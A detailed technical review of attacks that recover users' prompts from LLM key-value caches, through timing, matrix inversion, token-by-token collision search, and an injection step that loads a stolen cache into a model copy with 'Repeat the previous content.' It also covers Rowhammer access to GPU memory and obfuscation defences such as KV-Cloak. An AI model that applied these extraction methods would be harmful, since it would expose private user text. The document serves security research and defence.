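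An attacker could also wait for the score to fall between guesses. In a test designed to favour this strategy, the attacker succeeded 76.5 percent of the time, compared with about 0.5 percent for guessing alone. The test reset the score before each guess, kept the victim's text in the cache throughout and prevented the attacker's guesses from affecting later measurements. Yan and Zhang argue that a busy server would discard the victim's text during such a long attack. That is less certain on services that keep cached text for hours or days, as DeepSeek does according to Chu and colleagues.

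Mirage's scoring rule can also slow ordinary conversations. It treats everything after the sensitive prefix as one continuation, so a customer's second message about the same patient record counts as new text and could trigger a delay. The main latency test measured only a first request, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

Using one score for all customers would stop an attacker from getting more guesses by opening more accounts, but it would also make normal sharing look like an attack. When Yan and Zhang tried this with different customers asking different questions about the same text, Mirage delayed 93 percent of legitimate requests, and the time to first token rose from 25 to 87 milliseconds.

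## Reconstructing a prompt from a copied cache (the inversion, collision and injection attacks)

Timing attacks on a shared cache reveal only whether a guess was right. Someone who can copy the cached vectors doesn't need to measure delays, and giving each customer a separate cache doesn't stop them, because they read the memory or storage underneath. At the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Luo and colleagues presented three attacks, which they call inversion, collision and injection, that reconstruct the prompt from such a copy.

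### An operator who should not see the prompt

The attacker is the operator of a confidential service, which runs the model in a trusted execution environment so that the operator can't read customers' text. Such a service moves the cache out of the protected area in plaintext to reach high throughput, so the operator can copy it without breaching that area. The operator also has the model's weights, but can't see the temporary values inside the GPU.

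Luo and colleagues base this account on earlier work on confidential serving, not on a survey of services. They ran the attacks on caches from models they set up themselves. In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) assume a similar attacker, an infrastructure operator who can read a pool of offloaded cache blocks. They say their attack requires access to the cache, but they do not demonstrate gaining that access.

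An operator who doesn't have the weights may be able to find out which open model the service is built on and download it. The licence may require the provider to name the model, or the operator may be able to identify it from its behaviour.

### Inversion: solving for the input

Inversion reverses the calculation that produced the cache. If $R_i$ is the rotation that marks position $i$, the stored key is $k_i = R_i W_k x_i$ and the stored value is $v_i = W_v x_i$. When the weight matrices are square and invertible, the attacker can solve for the layer's input:

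$$x_i = W_k^{-1} R_i^{-1} k_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_i = W_v^{-1} v_i$$

In the first layer, $x_i$ comes directly from the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token in the model's vocabulary table. The attacker identifies the token by finding the closest entry in that table. This method recovered prompts almost perfectly from LLaMA-7B, an older model whose key and value matrices are square.

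Most newer models save memory by sharing each key-value head among several query heads, a design called grouped-query attention. LLaMA-3.1-8B, for example, turns an input of 4,096 numbers into a key of 1,024. Many different inputs would give the same key, so solving for the input from the key no longer gives a single solution.

Beyond the first layer, inversion fails for another reason. The attacker can still calculate $x_i$ if the matrices are square, but $x_i$ now mixes information from the token and the text before it. No vocabulary table lists these mixtures, so turning them back into words would require a separately trained model.

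LLaMA-3.2-1B was an exception, because inversion recovered its prompts from the first layer even though it uses grouped-query attention. Luo and colleagues used least squares, which finds a best-fitting input when there is no unique one. They attribute the success to the large size of the model's keys relative to its inputs, but Meta's published dimensions make this explanation doubtful. The 1B model reduces inputs of 2,048 numbers to keys of 512. The proportion is the same in LLaMA-3.1-8B and higher in LLaMA-3.2-3B, yet inversion failed on both.

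An attacker can also recover the tokens without inverting the matrix. Yi and colleagues point out that a first-layer value vector normally depends only on the token and the weights, so anyone with the weights can compute the vector for every token in the vocabulary and match each stored vector against them. This works as long as different tokens have distinguishable value vectors. Inversion's failure on grouped-query models therefore doesn't mean that their first-layer caches hide the text.

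### Collision: testing one token at a time

Collision works on any layer. The attacker runs a copy of the model, tries candidate tokens and compares the keys or values it produces with the stolen ones. Let $C_i$ be the stolen cache entry at position $i$, and $C_i(t)$ the entry the attacker's copy produces for candidate $t$ after the tokens recovered so far. The best candidate is the one with the smallest distance:

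$$\hat t_i = \arg\min_t \lVert C_i - C_i(t) \rVert$$

The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding numbers. The attacker adds each chosen token to the known text and moves to the next position. As in the timing attacks, confirming one token at a time keeps the search manageable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering a 50-token prompt takes at most 5 million tests.

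Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) had already used nearly the same search on hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*. They explain that the attacker should look for a close match instead of an exact one because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and rounding then changes the result slightly.

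Testing the whole vocabulary at every position is slow, so Luo and colleagues added three shortcuts:

1. The attacker's model ranks the candidates by how likely they are to come next, so the right token usually appears early.
2. The attacker tests candidates in batches of 256 and stops when one is unusually close to the stolen entry. By default, this means more than three standard deviations below the batch's average distance.
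3. The attacker can skip the least likely tokens altogether. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, testing only the top eighth of the vocabulary kept 96.1 percent of the accuracy and cut the average time per layer from 5.06 to 2.17 seconds.

Stopping early also causes most of the errors. If the distances of wrong tokens follow a normal distribution, about 0.135 percent of them fall below the three-standard-deviation threshold by chance. When the right token is 64th in the ranking, the attacker must first reject 63 wrong ones, and the chance of rejecting them all is

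$$(1 - 0.00135)^{63} \approx 0.92$$

An 8 percent risk of error per token would ruin the reconstruction of most long prompts. A wrong token also affects later positions, because beyond the first layer the attacker's model computes each later candidate's vectors from preceding text that contains the error.

A looser threshold accepts more wrong tokens, while a stricter one may reject the correct token and prolong the search. On the first layer of LLaMA-3.2-1B, a threshold of two standard deviations reduced the similarity score from 0.88 to 0.53, though the attack took only 1.17 seconds. At four standard deviations, the score was 0.72 and the attack took 21.58 seconds.

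### Calibrating the threshold

The attacker can choose a better threshold by sending known text through the service and reading the cache it produces. This is a chosen-input attack, meaning that the attacker submits inputs to learn how the system stores them. It shows how far right and wrong tokens usually are from the stored entry. If the right token is at rank $r$ and the threshold is $\tau$, the chance of choosing it is

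$$P(\text{success}) = P(d_{\text{wrong}} > \tau)^{\,r-1} \times P(d_{\text{right}} < \tau)$$

The first factor is the chance of rejecting every earlier wrong token, and the second is the chance of accepting the right one. Luo and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises this product for an assumed rank, which was 8 in their main tests. They measured the distances on a single paragraph of an essay about AI research. When the attacker had the exact weights, a calibrated threshold completely separated the distances for right and wrong tokens on this text.

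Thomas and colleagues also tuned their threshold on 50 prompts, then tested 1,000 others of up to 50 tokens each. At six depths in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they recovered 99.7 to 100 percent of prompts exactly. Ranking the candidates meant trying only about 100 per token, and a 50-token prompt typically took two minutes. The few failures mostly involved unexpected line breaks, hyphens or accidentally repeated words. In those cases, a more likely but wrong token ranked ahead of the correct one and passed the threshold.

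### Injection: asking the model to repeat the text

The injection attack uses a copy of the model to read the stolen cache. The cache can't produce text by itself because attention also needs a query, and the server doesn't store old queries. The attacker loads the cache into the copy and adds a new instruction, such as "Repeat the previous content." Processing the instruction creates new queries, which the model compares with the stolen keys as if the customer's conversation were continuing. The model then repeats or paraphrases what it can retrieve.

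The injection attack takes one ordinary generation, with no search through the vocabulary, but the attacker needs the cache from every layer, whereas the collision attack needs the cache from only one. That difference could matter if a service splits a model's layers over several machines and the attacker can read the data of just one of them.

Luo and colleagues argue that injection would still work after a server discards less important parts of the cache to save memory, because the remaining vectors would preserve the general meaning. They report no measurements of this.

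Cached vectors can also reveal text that is not in the copied part. For a small test in *KV-Repurpose* (2026), the researchers put a family name just before a passage in a prompt and cached only the passage. When they reused that cache to answer questions in a new prompt, the model sometimes produced the name. Removing a prompt's private opening from a saved cache may therefore leave traces of that opening in the rest.

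### Measuring the recovered text

Luo and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and attacked the first, middle and last layers separately. They scored the results with two measures of how similar the recovered text was to the original.

ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. In its usual form, if that series has $\ell$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is

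$$F = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

For example, suppose the original is "Please email the contract to Anna Weber today" and the recovered text is "Please send the contract to Anna Weber". The shared series has six words and the texts have eight and seven, so the score is $2 \times 6/(8 + 7) = 0.8$.

BERTScore compares meaning. A language model turns each token of both texts into a vector that reflects its context. If $a_i$ are the vectors of the $m$ original tokens and $b_j$ those of the $n$ recovered ones, then

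$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \max_j \cos(a_i, b_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \max_i \cos(a_i, b_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. $R$ measures how well the recovered text covers the original, $P$ measures how much of the recovered text has a counterpart in the original, and $F$ combines the two. If the recovered text has "physician" where the original has "doctor", the word can therefore get most of the score of an exact match, while ROUGE-L would count it as a miss.

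Neither score measures the share of prompts that an attack recovered exactly. A BERTScore of 0.58 doesn't mean 58 percent of the words were right, and a text with one wrong digit in an account number could still score close to 1. In these tests, failed attacks usually scored below 0.1.

### Results by layer

The table gives average BERTScores. Where it lists three numbers, they are for the first, middle and last layers. In the first five rows, the attacker had the target model's exact weights.

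| Target model | Inversion, first layer | Collision | Calibrated collision | Injection, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.00 | 0.45 / 0.77 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.79 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.06 | 0.78 / 0.67 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.87 / 0.65 / 0.76 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.62 |
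| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.23 | 0.92 / 0.55 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Distilled, attacked with base weights | 0.08 | 0.64 / 0.49 / 0.64 | 0.89 / 0.26 / 0.76 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, attacked with LLaMA-7B's weights | 0.07 | 0.06 / 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.09 |

When the attacker had the model's exact weights, the calibrated collision attack recovered prompts nearly perfectly at every depth. Its ROUGE-L scores were at least 0.977, so it recovered the wording as well as the meaning. It did equally well on LLaMA-3.2-1B with two other datasets, one of general instructions and one of school mathematics problems.

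Calibration raised the score from 0.45 to 1.00 even in the first layer of LLaMA-7B. The cache held the same information in both tests, and the lower score came from the early-stopping rule. The uncalibrated scores therefore greatly underestimate what the cache reveals.

Injection averaged a BERTScore of 0.58 and a ROUGE-L score of 0.42. These averages match the first six rows and leave out the test with unrelated weights. Results varied with the instruction, and on the 3B model "Summarize what I said." scored 0.27, half as much as the request to repeat the content. Luo and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-7B leaked the most through injection because it doesn't use grouped-query attention. It was the only model without it that they attacked with matching weights, and it also differs from the others in age and training.

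### How much depends on the weights

The sixth row of the table gives results for an attacker who has only a related model. The service ran a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained further to imitate its reasoning model, while the attacker used the original weights. The results were mixed, although Luo and colleagues call the attack highly effective in this setting. Calibrated collision recovered most of the text from the first layer, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.87, but the score was only 0.12 in the middle layer and 0.48 in the last.

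Calibration made the middle-layer result worse, reducing the BERTScore from 0.49 to 0.26. Luo and colleagues had set the threshold by assuming that the right token would be among the first eight or so candidates. When they tried other ranks, no assumed rank up to 128 improved on the uncalibrated attack in this layer. In the last layer, assuming a rank between 64 and 128 raised accuracy by 39 percent.

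Small error rates also compound over a long prompt. In a last-layer example where the right token ranked 64th, a calibrated threshold raised the estimated success rate per token from 91.79 to 97.82 percent. If every token were that hard to find and errors were independent, the chance of recovering 50 tokens in a row would rise from about 1 percent to about 33 percent.

Injection's score fell much less, from 0.62 on the original model's cache to 0.61 on the further-trained model's. Although the attacker's model had different weights from the further-trained one, it could still use most of the cache.

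All three attacks failed when the attacker used LLaMA-7B's weights against LLaMA-2-7B, probably because Meta trained the two models separately, so their vectors represent the same words in unrelated ways. Luo and colleagues describe the difference between the models as one of architecture, but the two have almost the same structure.

Despite this failure, keeping the weights secret may not protect the cache from its operator. A first-layer value vector depends only on its token, so an operator who can submit text and read the resulting cache could record the vector for each token in the vocabulary. A few long prompts would be enough to cover a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The operator could then identify another customer's tokens by matching their cached vectors to the recorded ones, without knowing the weights. Luo and colleagues used known inputs only to set the threshold and didn't test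 this approach.

### Compressed and hybrid caches

The seven models in these tests store ordinary keys and values for each token, but many newer ones do not. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Kvedaras and Rasymas, 2026) lists what recent open-weight models store. Some DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models store a compressed vector for each token and rebuild the keys and values from it. Many also have layers that summarise the whole prompt in a state of fixed size, with no separate entry for each token.

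While studying how to transfer a conversation from one model to another, Kvedaras and Rasymas also tested whether cached vectors identify their tokens. They trained a linear map to predict each token's embedding from its cached vector, then chose the nearest embedding in the whole vocabulary. In Kimi-VL, a model that caches compressed vectors, this method correctly identified all tokens held out of training from the first layer's vectors, 97.5 percent from the second's and 93.4 percent from the third's.

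The method, a deliberately simple trained map, identified at least 20 percent of tokens in every cached layer tested, and typically 50 to 80 percent, with lower accuracy in the middle layers. The tests included models with grouped-query attention. Algebraic inversion fails on those models because it allows for every possible input vector. The map is trained on the vectors that real tokens produce, so it can recover much of the text from layers where inversion recovers almost nothing. It also needs no search and no knowledge of the preceding text.

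Fixed-size states would need a different attack, because they have no separate entries to match against tokens. But models that use them usually also have layers with ordinary or compressed caches. Kimi-K3, for example, has 69 layers with fixed-size states and 24 that store a compressed vector for every token. Since the collision attack needs only one layer, the fixed-size states probably offer little protection if the attacker can also copy the other layers' caches.

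### Whether a co-tenant could obtain the copy

No published attack appears to have copied a KV cache from another tenant's GPU memory and reconstructed the prompt from it. The timing and contention attacks on shared GPUs reveal which memory a victim uses, or when, but not its contents. LeftoverLocals copied a victim's data, but from the GPU's small local memory rather than the KV cache.

In the closest result, one customer of a llama.cpp server could load another customer's saved conversation and get the model to repeat a secret from it, because the server didn't check who owned the conversation. This works like injection, except that the attacker never has the cached vectors and the server runs the model.

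Rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change, may offer a more general route. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used it on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 in *GPUBreach*. Their unprivileged program changed bits in its own page table, which determines the physical memory it may use, and gained access to all of the GPU's memory. They then stole cryptographic keys and copied the weights of a running language model, which showed them which of four model families the victim was using.

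The attack that captured keys did not copy a KV cache, but a cache might be an easier target. A key stayed in memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, and the attack captured it in 44 of 1,000 attempts. A prefix cache can keep a prompt for much longer, and one layer's entries for a 2,000-token prompt on Llama-3.1-8B take up only about 8 MB. At the speeds Lin and colleagues measured, copying those entries would take roughly a millisecond. The attacker would still have to find the right blocks and put them in order.

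The attack also needs a GPU that has GDDR6 memory and has error correction turned off. Two cloud providers offered the A6000 with error correction off by default. Lin and colleagues did not target large data-centre GPUs such as the H100, which use a different type of memory, and they knew of no Rowhammer attack on those GPUs.

An attacker may also be able to change a cache without being able to read it. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) studies a co-tenant who uses Rowhammer to flip one bit in a shared vLLM cache block, so that an application gives wrong answers. This attacker can't read the prompts and has no copy of the cache from which to reconstruct them.

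## Disguising the cache with secret matrices (KV-Cloak)

Anyone with the model's weights can work out the prompt from a copied KV cache by computing the same vectors and comparing them. Obfuscation tries to prevent this by disguising the vectors with secret, reversible transformations that need less computation than standard encryption. Luo and colleagues proposed one such scheme, KV-Cloak, in the same paper as their attacks, and designed it to avoid the weaknesses of KV-Shield, an earlier and simpler scheme. The server applies KV-Cloak before a cache leaves the protected area and reverses it when the cache returns.

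### KV-Shield's fixed shuffle

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference*, wanted to protect chats on a phone from a malicious program that reads the GPU's local memory, as in the LeftoverLocals attack. They assumed the program could capture the KV cache this way, although LeftoverLocals captured the final layer's input.

Hiding the whole cache in the device's trusted execution environment was impractical because the four small devices the paper lists reserve only 15 to 32 MiB of memory for that environment, while LLaMA2-7B's cache takes 1 MiB per token at 32-bit precision. The paper also considers homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. One attention step at LLaMA2-7B's size took 0.00018 seconds without encryption, 25.6 seconds with one encryption library and 867 seconds with another.

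KV-Shield instead leaves the cache outside and shuffles the numbers within each vector. Let $\Pi$ be a secret permutation matrix, which puts a vector's entries in a different order. The trusted environment applies it once to a layer's query, key and value weights, so the GPU produces $\Pi q_i$, $\Pi k_j$ and $\Pi v_j$. The attention scores stay the same because the query and key have the same new order:

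$$(\Pi q_i) \cdot (\Pi k_j) = q_i \cdot k_j$$

The attention output is then $\Pi o_i$, and the trusted environment restores its order before the model continues.

In Yang and colleagues' test, restoring the order took 4.3 seconds for one layer, which would be more than two minutes per token for a 32-layer model. They call this too slow for real-time use. The step only rearranges 4,096 numbers, so most of the delay probably came from the test program, which ran simple loops on an emulated machine. Yang and colleagues showed algebraically that the model's output would not change, but they reported no test with a complete model.

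Luo and colleagues criticise KV-Shield on three grounds. One is that shuffling a vector doesn't change the numbers in it, so their statistics stay the same. For example, $(0.2, -1.1, 0.7)$ and its shuffled version $(0.7, 0.2, -1.1)$ both become $(-1.1, 0.2, 0.7)$ when sorted. An attacker can sort the stolen vector, sort the vector for each candidate token and look for the closest match. Yi and colleagues note that Thomas and colleagues had already recovered text from shuffled hidden states by comparing sorted values.

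The shuffle also never changes. An attacker who can submit text and read the resulting cache knows what the original vector should be and can see where each number has moved. A few tokens should be enough to work out the whole permutation, which is the same for every other customer's cache.

The last objection is that KV-Shield doesn't work with rotary position embedding, which rotates the entries of a key in fixed pairs, each pair at its own speed. After a shuffle, entries are in the wrong pairs and rotate at the wrong speeds, so the attention scores change. Yang and colleagues' equations leave out the rotation. They also treat attention as a single head, but a shuffle that moved entries between heads would change each head's scores.

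*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) adds that KV-Shield loads the shuffled weights onto a GPU it doesn't trust. If the model is public, an attacker who sees those weights can match them to the originals and work out the permutation without submitting any text. KV-Shield assumes that the attacker can read only local memory, but LeftoverLocals found model weights there too.

### Two secret matrices

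KV-Cloak trusts the GPU and protects the cache only while it is elsewhere. It works on one cache block at a time. For one attention head, let $K$ be a matrix with a row for each of the block's $b$ tokens and a column for each of the $d$ numbers in a key. The simplest version of the scheme, which Luo and colleagues describe in order to reject it, stores

$$K' = SKM$$

where $S$ is a secret $b \times b$ matrix and $M$ a secret $d \times d$ matrix. Both are invertible, so the server can recover the block as $K = S^{-1}K'M^{-1}$. The same method protects the values, with secrets of their own.

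With 16 tokens and 128 numbers per key, every stored number is a weighted sum of all 2,048 numbers in the block. Sorting no longer helps, because the original numbers don't appear in the stored block.

A chosen-input attack still breaks this version. Suppose the attacker submits two prompts with known blocks $K_1$ and $K_2$ and subtracts the stored results:

$$K_1' - K_2' = S(K_1 - K_2)M$$

If the two blocks differed in only one number, at row $i$ and column $j$, the result would be column $i$ of $S$ multiplied by row $j$ of $M$, times the size of the difference. Repeating this for other rows and columns would reveal both matrices, except for a scale factor that cancels when the attacker uses them together. An attacker using real prompts can't change a single number at will, because changing a token changes its whole vector, but Luo and colleagues argue that carefully chosen prompts can get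 close enough.

An attacker with the model's weights may not need such precise differences. For any known block, the equation above can be rewritten as

$$K'M^{-1} = SK$$

which is linear in the unknown entries of $M^{-1}$ and $S$. There are $128^2 + 16^2 = 16{,}640$ of these, and each block supplies 2,048 equations. Nine blocks, or 144 tokens of sufficiently varied text, would therefore supply enough equations to solve for both matrices.

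### A new shuffle for every block

To prevent this, KV-Cloak shuffles the rows of each block before mixing them. It picks a new random permutation matrix $P$ every time:

$$K' = SPKM$$

The attacker still knows which vectors went into the block but no longer knows their order, so neither of the calculations above works directly.

This shuffle doesn't affect the model's answer because attention is a weighted sum over tokens, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The rotary embedding already encodes each token's position in its key. The server only has to keep each key with its value, and it can use the rows in shuffled order without storing $P$.

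Repeated text is a problem, however. If a prompt repeats one word throughout a block, all the rows of the first layer's values are the same. Shuffling identical rows changes nothing, which leaves only the fixed matrices $S$ and $M$. KV-Cloak therefore adds a secret mask $A$ that makes rows differ even when the text repeats:

$$K' = SP(K + A)M$$

The server hasn't stored the order of the rows, but it can still find the mask when it needs to remove it, because the mask values are large. Let $\theta$ be the largest absolute value among the keys the model produces for a sample text. Luo and colleagues choose mask values between $3\theta$ and $4\theta$. If the customer's keys stay within $\theta$, every masked number is between $2\theta$ and $5\theta$, while every other number has an absolute value of at most $\theta$.

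After reversing $S$ and $M$, the server can locate the large numbers. If each row has its mask in a different set of columns, the positions of these numbers reveal the whole permutation. The released code, which Yi and colleagues examined, uses a mask that fills only one row. The server finds that row, subtracts the mask and leaves the other rows shuffled. Someone without the secrets sees only mixtures of masked and unmasked rows.

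### Folding a matrix into the model

Multiplying every block by $M$ would require the most computation of any step. KV-Cloak avoids this step by changing the model's weights in advance so that the model produces disguised keys directly.

For this to work, $M$ must be compatible with the rotation $R_i$ that marks position $i$. Luo and colleagues show that $M$ can act only on the same pairs of numbers as the rotary embedding, using blocks of the form

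$$\begin{pmatrix} t & -u \\ u & t \end{pmatrix}$$

Such a block rotates a pair and may also scale it. Two rotations in the same plane give the same result in either order, so the model can apply $M$ before or after the position rotation. Restricting $M$ to these blocks makes it much simpler. For a 128-number key, the default version, which only rotates, has 64 secret angles, while an unrestricted matrix has 16,384 entries.

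The server replaces the key and query weights with

$$W_k' = M^{\top} W_k, \qquad W_q' = M^{-1} W_q$$

where $\top$ marks a matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Because $M$ is compatible with the rotations, the new keys and queries are $k_j' = M^{\top}k_j$ and $q_i' = M^{-1}q_i$. Their scores are the same as before:

$$q_i' \cdot k_j' = q_i^{\top}(M^{-1})^{\top}M^{\top}k_j = q_i \cdot k_j$$

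The values have their own matrix, $M_v$. The model produces $v_j' = M_v^{\top}v_j$, so the attention output becomes $o_i' = M_v^{\top}o_i$. A layer normally multiplies its attention output by another weight matrix, $W_o$. Replacing this with $W_o' = W_o(M_v^{\top})^{-1}$ cancels the disguise:

$$W_o'\,o_i' = W_o(M_v^{\top})^{-1}M_v^{\top}o_i = W_o\,o_i$$

The server still has to shuffle the rows, add the mask and apply $S$ to each block, then reverse the mask and $S$ when it loads the block. Folding $M$ into the weights reduces the multiplications per block from about $b^3 + 2b^2d + 2bd^2$ to $b^3 + 2b^2d$. For 16-token blocks of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the number falls from 593,920 to 69,632. Each block is independent, so a server such as vLLM can still move or copy it without the secrets.

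### Tests against the three attacks

Luo and colleagues repeated their inversion, collision and injection attacks on caches protected by KV-Cloak. Across six models, the recovered text had BERTScores between 0.03 and 0.12, about what a random string would score. ROUGE-L scores were at most 0.07. Even the calibrated collision attack did no better than the others.

These tests show only that an attacker can't treat a disguised cache as an ordinary one. The attacks compared the stored vectors with undisguised ones or loaded them into an unmodified model, without first trying to solve for the secrets. The simple version $K' = SKM$ would probably have passed the same tests, even though Luo and colleagues had already explained how to break it.

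They also compared KV-Cloak with adding random noise to the cache. They set the amount of noise using differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can depend on any particular input. If $N(x)$ is the noisy cache for input $x$, then for any two inputs $x$ and $y$ and any set of possible results $E$,

$$\Pr[N(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[N(y) \in E] + \delta$$

A smaller privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, means stronger privacy and more noise. At budgets of 1 and 10, LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy fell to about 5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and to zero on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage. Random guessing on MMLU would score about 25 percent, so the model was probably no longer producing valid answers.

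Luo and colleagues used a budget of $10^8$ for the main comparison, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. At this budget, the formula allows probabilities to differ by a factor with more than 43 million digits, so it guarantees no meaningful privacy. The table shows how this noise affected accuracy and the calibrated collision attack. The last column gives BERTScores for the first, middle and last layers.

| Model | MMLU: plain / KV-Cloak / noise | SQuAD: plain / KV-Cloak / noise | Collision attack despite noise |
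|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.304 / 0.304 / 0.016 | 0.646 / 0.652 / 0.000 | 0.109 / 0.937 / 0.991 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.335 / 0.335 / 0.262 | 0.457 / 0.458 / 0.258 | 0.973 / 0.995 / 1.000 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.619 / 0.619 / 0.379 | 0.652 / 0.652 / 0.012 | 0.967 / 0.938 / 1.000 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.668 / 0.668 / 0.283 | 0.708 / 0.709 / 0.026 | 0.639 / 0.986 / 0.999 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Distilled | 0.584 / 0.584 / 0.108 | 0.568 / 0.570 / 0.001 | 0.526 / 0.267 / 0.824 |
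| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.620 / 0.620 / 0.042 | 0.630 / 0.632 / 0.000 | 0.331 / 0.432 / 0.373 |

The noise made most of the models useless, but the attack still recovered nearly all the text from the middle and last layers of four of them. Only Qwen gained much protection in every layer.

The attack tolerates noise because it compares whole vectors. If the stolen entry is $C + n$, where $n$ is the noise, its squared distance from a candidate's entry $C(t)$ is

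$$\lVert C - C(t) \rVert^2 + \lVert n \rVert^2 + 2\,n \cdot (C - C(t))$$

The middle term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one is closest. The last term is random and tends to be small compared with the first when a vector has many entries. The model doesn't benefit from this, because it must calculate with the noisy vectors in every layer.

### How exactly KV-Cloak preserves answers

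KV-Cloak left MMLU scores unchanged to three decimal places and changed SQuAD scores by at most 0.006. Luo and colleagues call it virtually lossless. But an MMLU answer takes only one output token and SQuAD answers are short, so these tests provide little evidence about long responses.

Yi and colleagues applied a stricter test to two models. They protected and restored a cache, continued the text and compared the model's scores for possible next tokens with those from an unprotected run. A check passed if the top-scoring token was the same and all scores were within a fixed tolerance. At 32-bit precision, 11,780 of 18,060 checks passed, and nearly all the failures involved blocks that mixed real tokens with padding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, only 172 passed.

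The algebra is exact, but computers round the results. Bfloat16 keeps only about two or three significant digits, so adding a large mask to a small number loses some of the small number's digits. Multiplying by $S$ then spreads the error to other rows. These rounding errors probably explain at least some of the failures. Benchmark scores can still stay the same if the model chooses the right answer.

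### What KV-Cloak costs

Luo and colleagues timed KV-Cloak on LLaMA-3.1-8B with 16-token blocks. With $M$ folded into the weights, it took 15.41 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache. Encrypting the cache with AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, took 3,020.9 milliseconds per gigabyte, and computing the cache during prefill took 3,438.5. By these figures, KV-Cloak adds 0.45 percent to prefill time and AES adds 88 percent.

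For a 2,000-token prompt, whose cache takes up about 262 MB, KV-Cloak would take about 4 milliseconds, AES about 792 and prefill about 901.

Prefill took 3.4 seconds in the test, which makes both additions look smaller than they would on a fast server. At 16 bits per number, a gigabyte holds the cache for about 7,600 tokens. An A100 at full speed could process those in roughly 0.4 seconds, and KV-Cloak's 15.41 milliseconds would be about 4 percent of that. No real server reaches the GPU's full speed, but an optimised one would come much closer than this test did.

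In a separate test, Luo and colleagues timed the full MMLU benchmark. KV-Cloak slowed the six models by 2.9 to 10.2 percent, and LLaMA-3.1-8B by 3.45 percent. They regard this as a worst case, because for each question the server must protect and restore the whole prompt's cache to produce a single output token. They ran the scheme as a series of ordinary operations in the machine-learning library PyTorch, without writing faster GPU code for it.

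KV-Cloak may also take longer on short prompts than the time per gigabyte suggests. Yi and colleagues timed it on an A100 without folding $M$ into the weights. It took 32 to 33 milliseconds to protect a cache and 50 to 52 to restore it, whether the prompt had about 50 tokens or more than 500. The constant time suggests that most of it was spent starting many small GPU operations. The estimate of 4 milliseconds for a 2,000-token prompt relies on the time shrinking in proportion to the cache, so it may be too low without further optimisation.

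### Whether the AES benchmark is fair

The case for obfuscation depends on standard encryption being too slow, but the AES result greatly exaggerates the difference in speed. At 3,020.9 milliseconds per gigabyte, AES processed only about 0.33 GB per second. Most server processors have special instructions that can run AES far faster.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that one processor core reached about 13.9 GB per second with AES-256-GCM, which encrypts data and detects changes to it. Cao (2026), in *Encrypting KV cache at rest using LMCache*, gives a more conservative figure of 4 to 8 GB per second per core for AES-128-GCM, which LMCache now offers for caches in remote storage.

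| Operation | Time per GB | Time for 262 MB |
|---|---|---|
| KV-Cloak, with $M$ folded into the weights | 15.41 ms | 4 ms |
| AES-256-GCM, one core with AES instructions | 72 ms | 19 ms |
| AES-128-GCM, one core, Cao's range | 125–250 ms | 33–66 ms |
| AES in Luo and colleagues' test | 3,020.9 ms | 792 ms |
| Prefill in Luo and colleagues' test | 3,438.5 ms | 901 ms |

The fast AES figures cover either encryption or decryption, so doing both to the cache would take about twice as long. If Luo and colleagues' AES time includes both steps, their test was still about 6 to 21 times slower than one core with AES instructions. KV-Cloak keeps an advantage over fast AES, but it is much smaller than the factor of nearly 200 in their results.

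*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports tests on a system that encrypts all data passing between a processor and its GPU. Disabling the processor's main encryption instructions reduced the combined transfer speed in both directions from 40.4 to 5.5 GB per second.

A serial test also doesn't measure AES-GCM's ability to run in parallel. The cipher encrypts each small block of data separately, so many cores can work on one cache at once, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains. The same report estimates that AES-256-GCM takes about 75 simple operations per byte. A GPU performing 10 trillion such operations per second would need at least 7.5 milliseconds per gigabyte, about half of KV-Cloak's measured time, though a real GPU program would be slower.

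These speeds don't include the time needed to move the cache from the GPU to the main processor for AES. KV-Cloak can disguise the cache on the GPU instead. In *The Serialized Bridge*, each encrypted transfer had a fixed delay of about 0.33 milliseconds. Sending a 2,000-token cache as 125 separate blocks would therefore add about 41 milliseconds of fixed delay, so a server should group blocks into larger transfers. If the server is moving the cache out of GPU memory anyway, both methods require the transfer.

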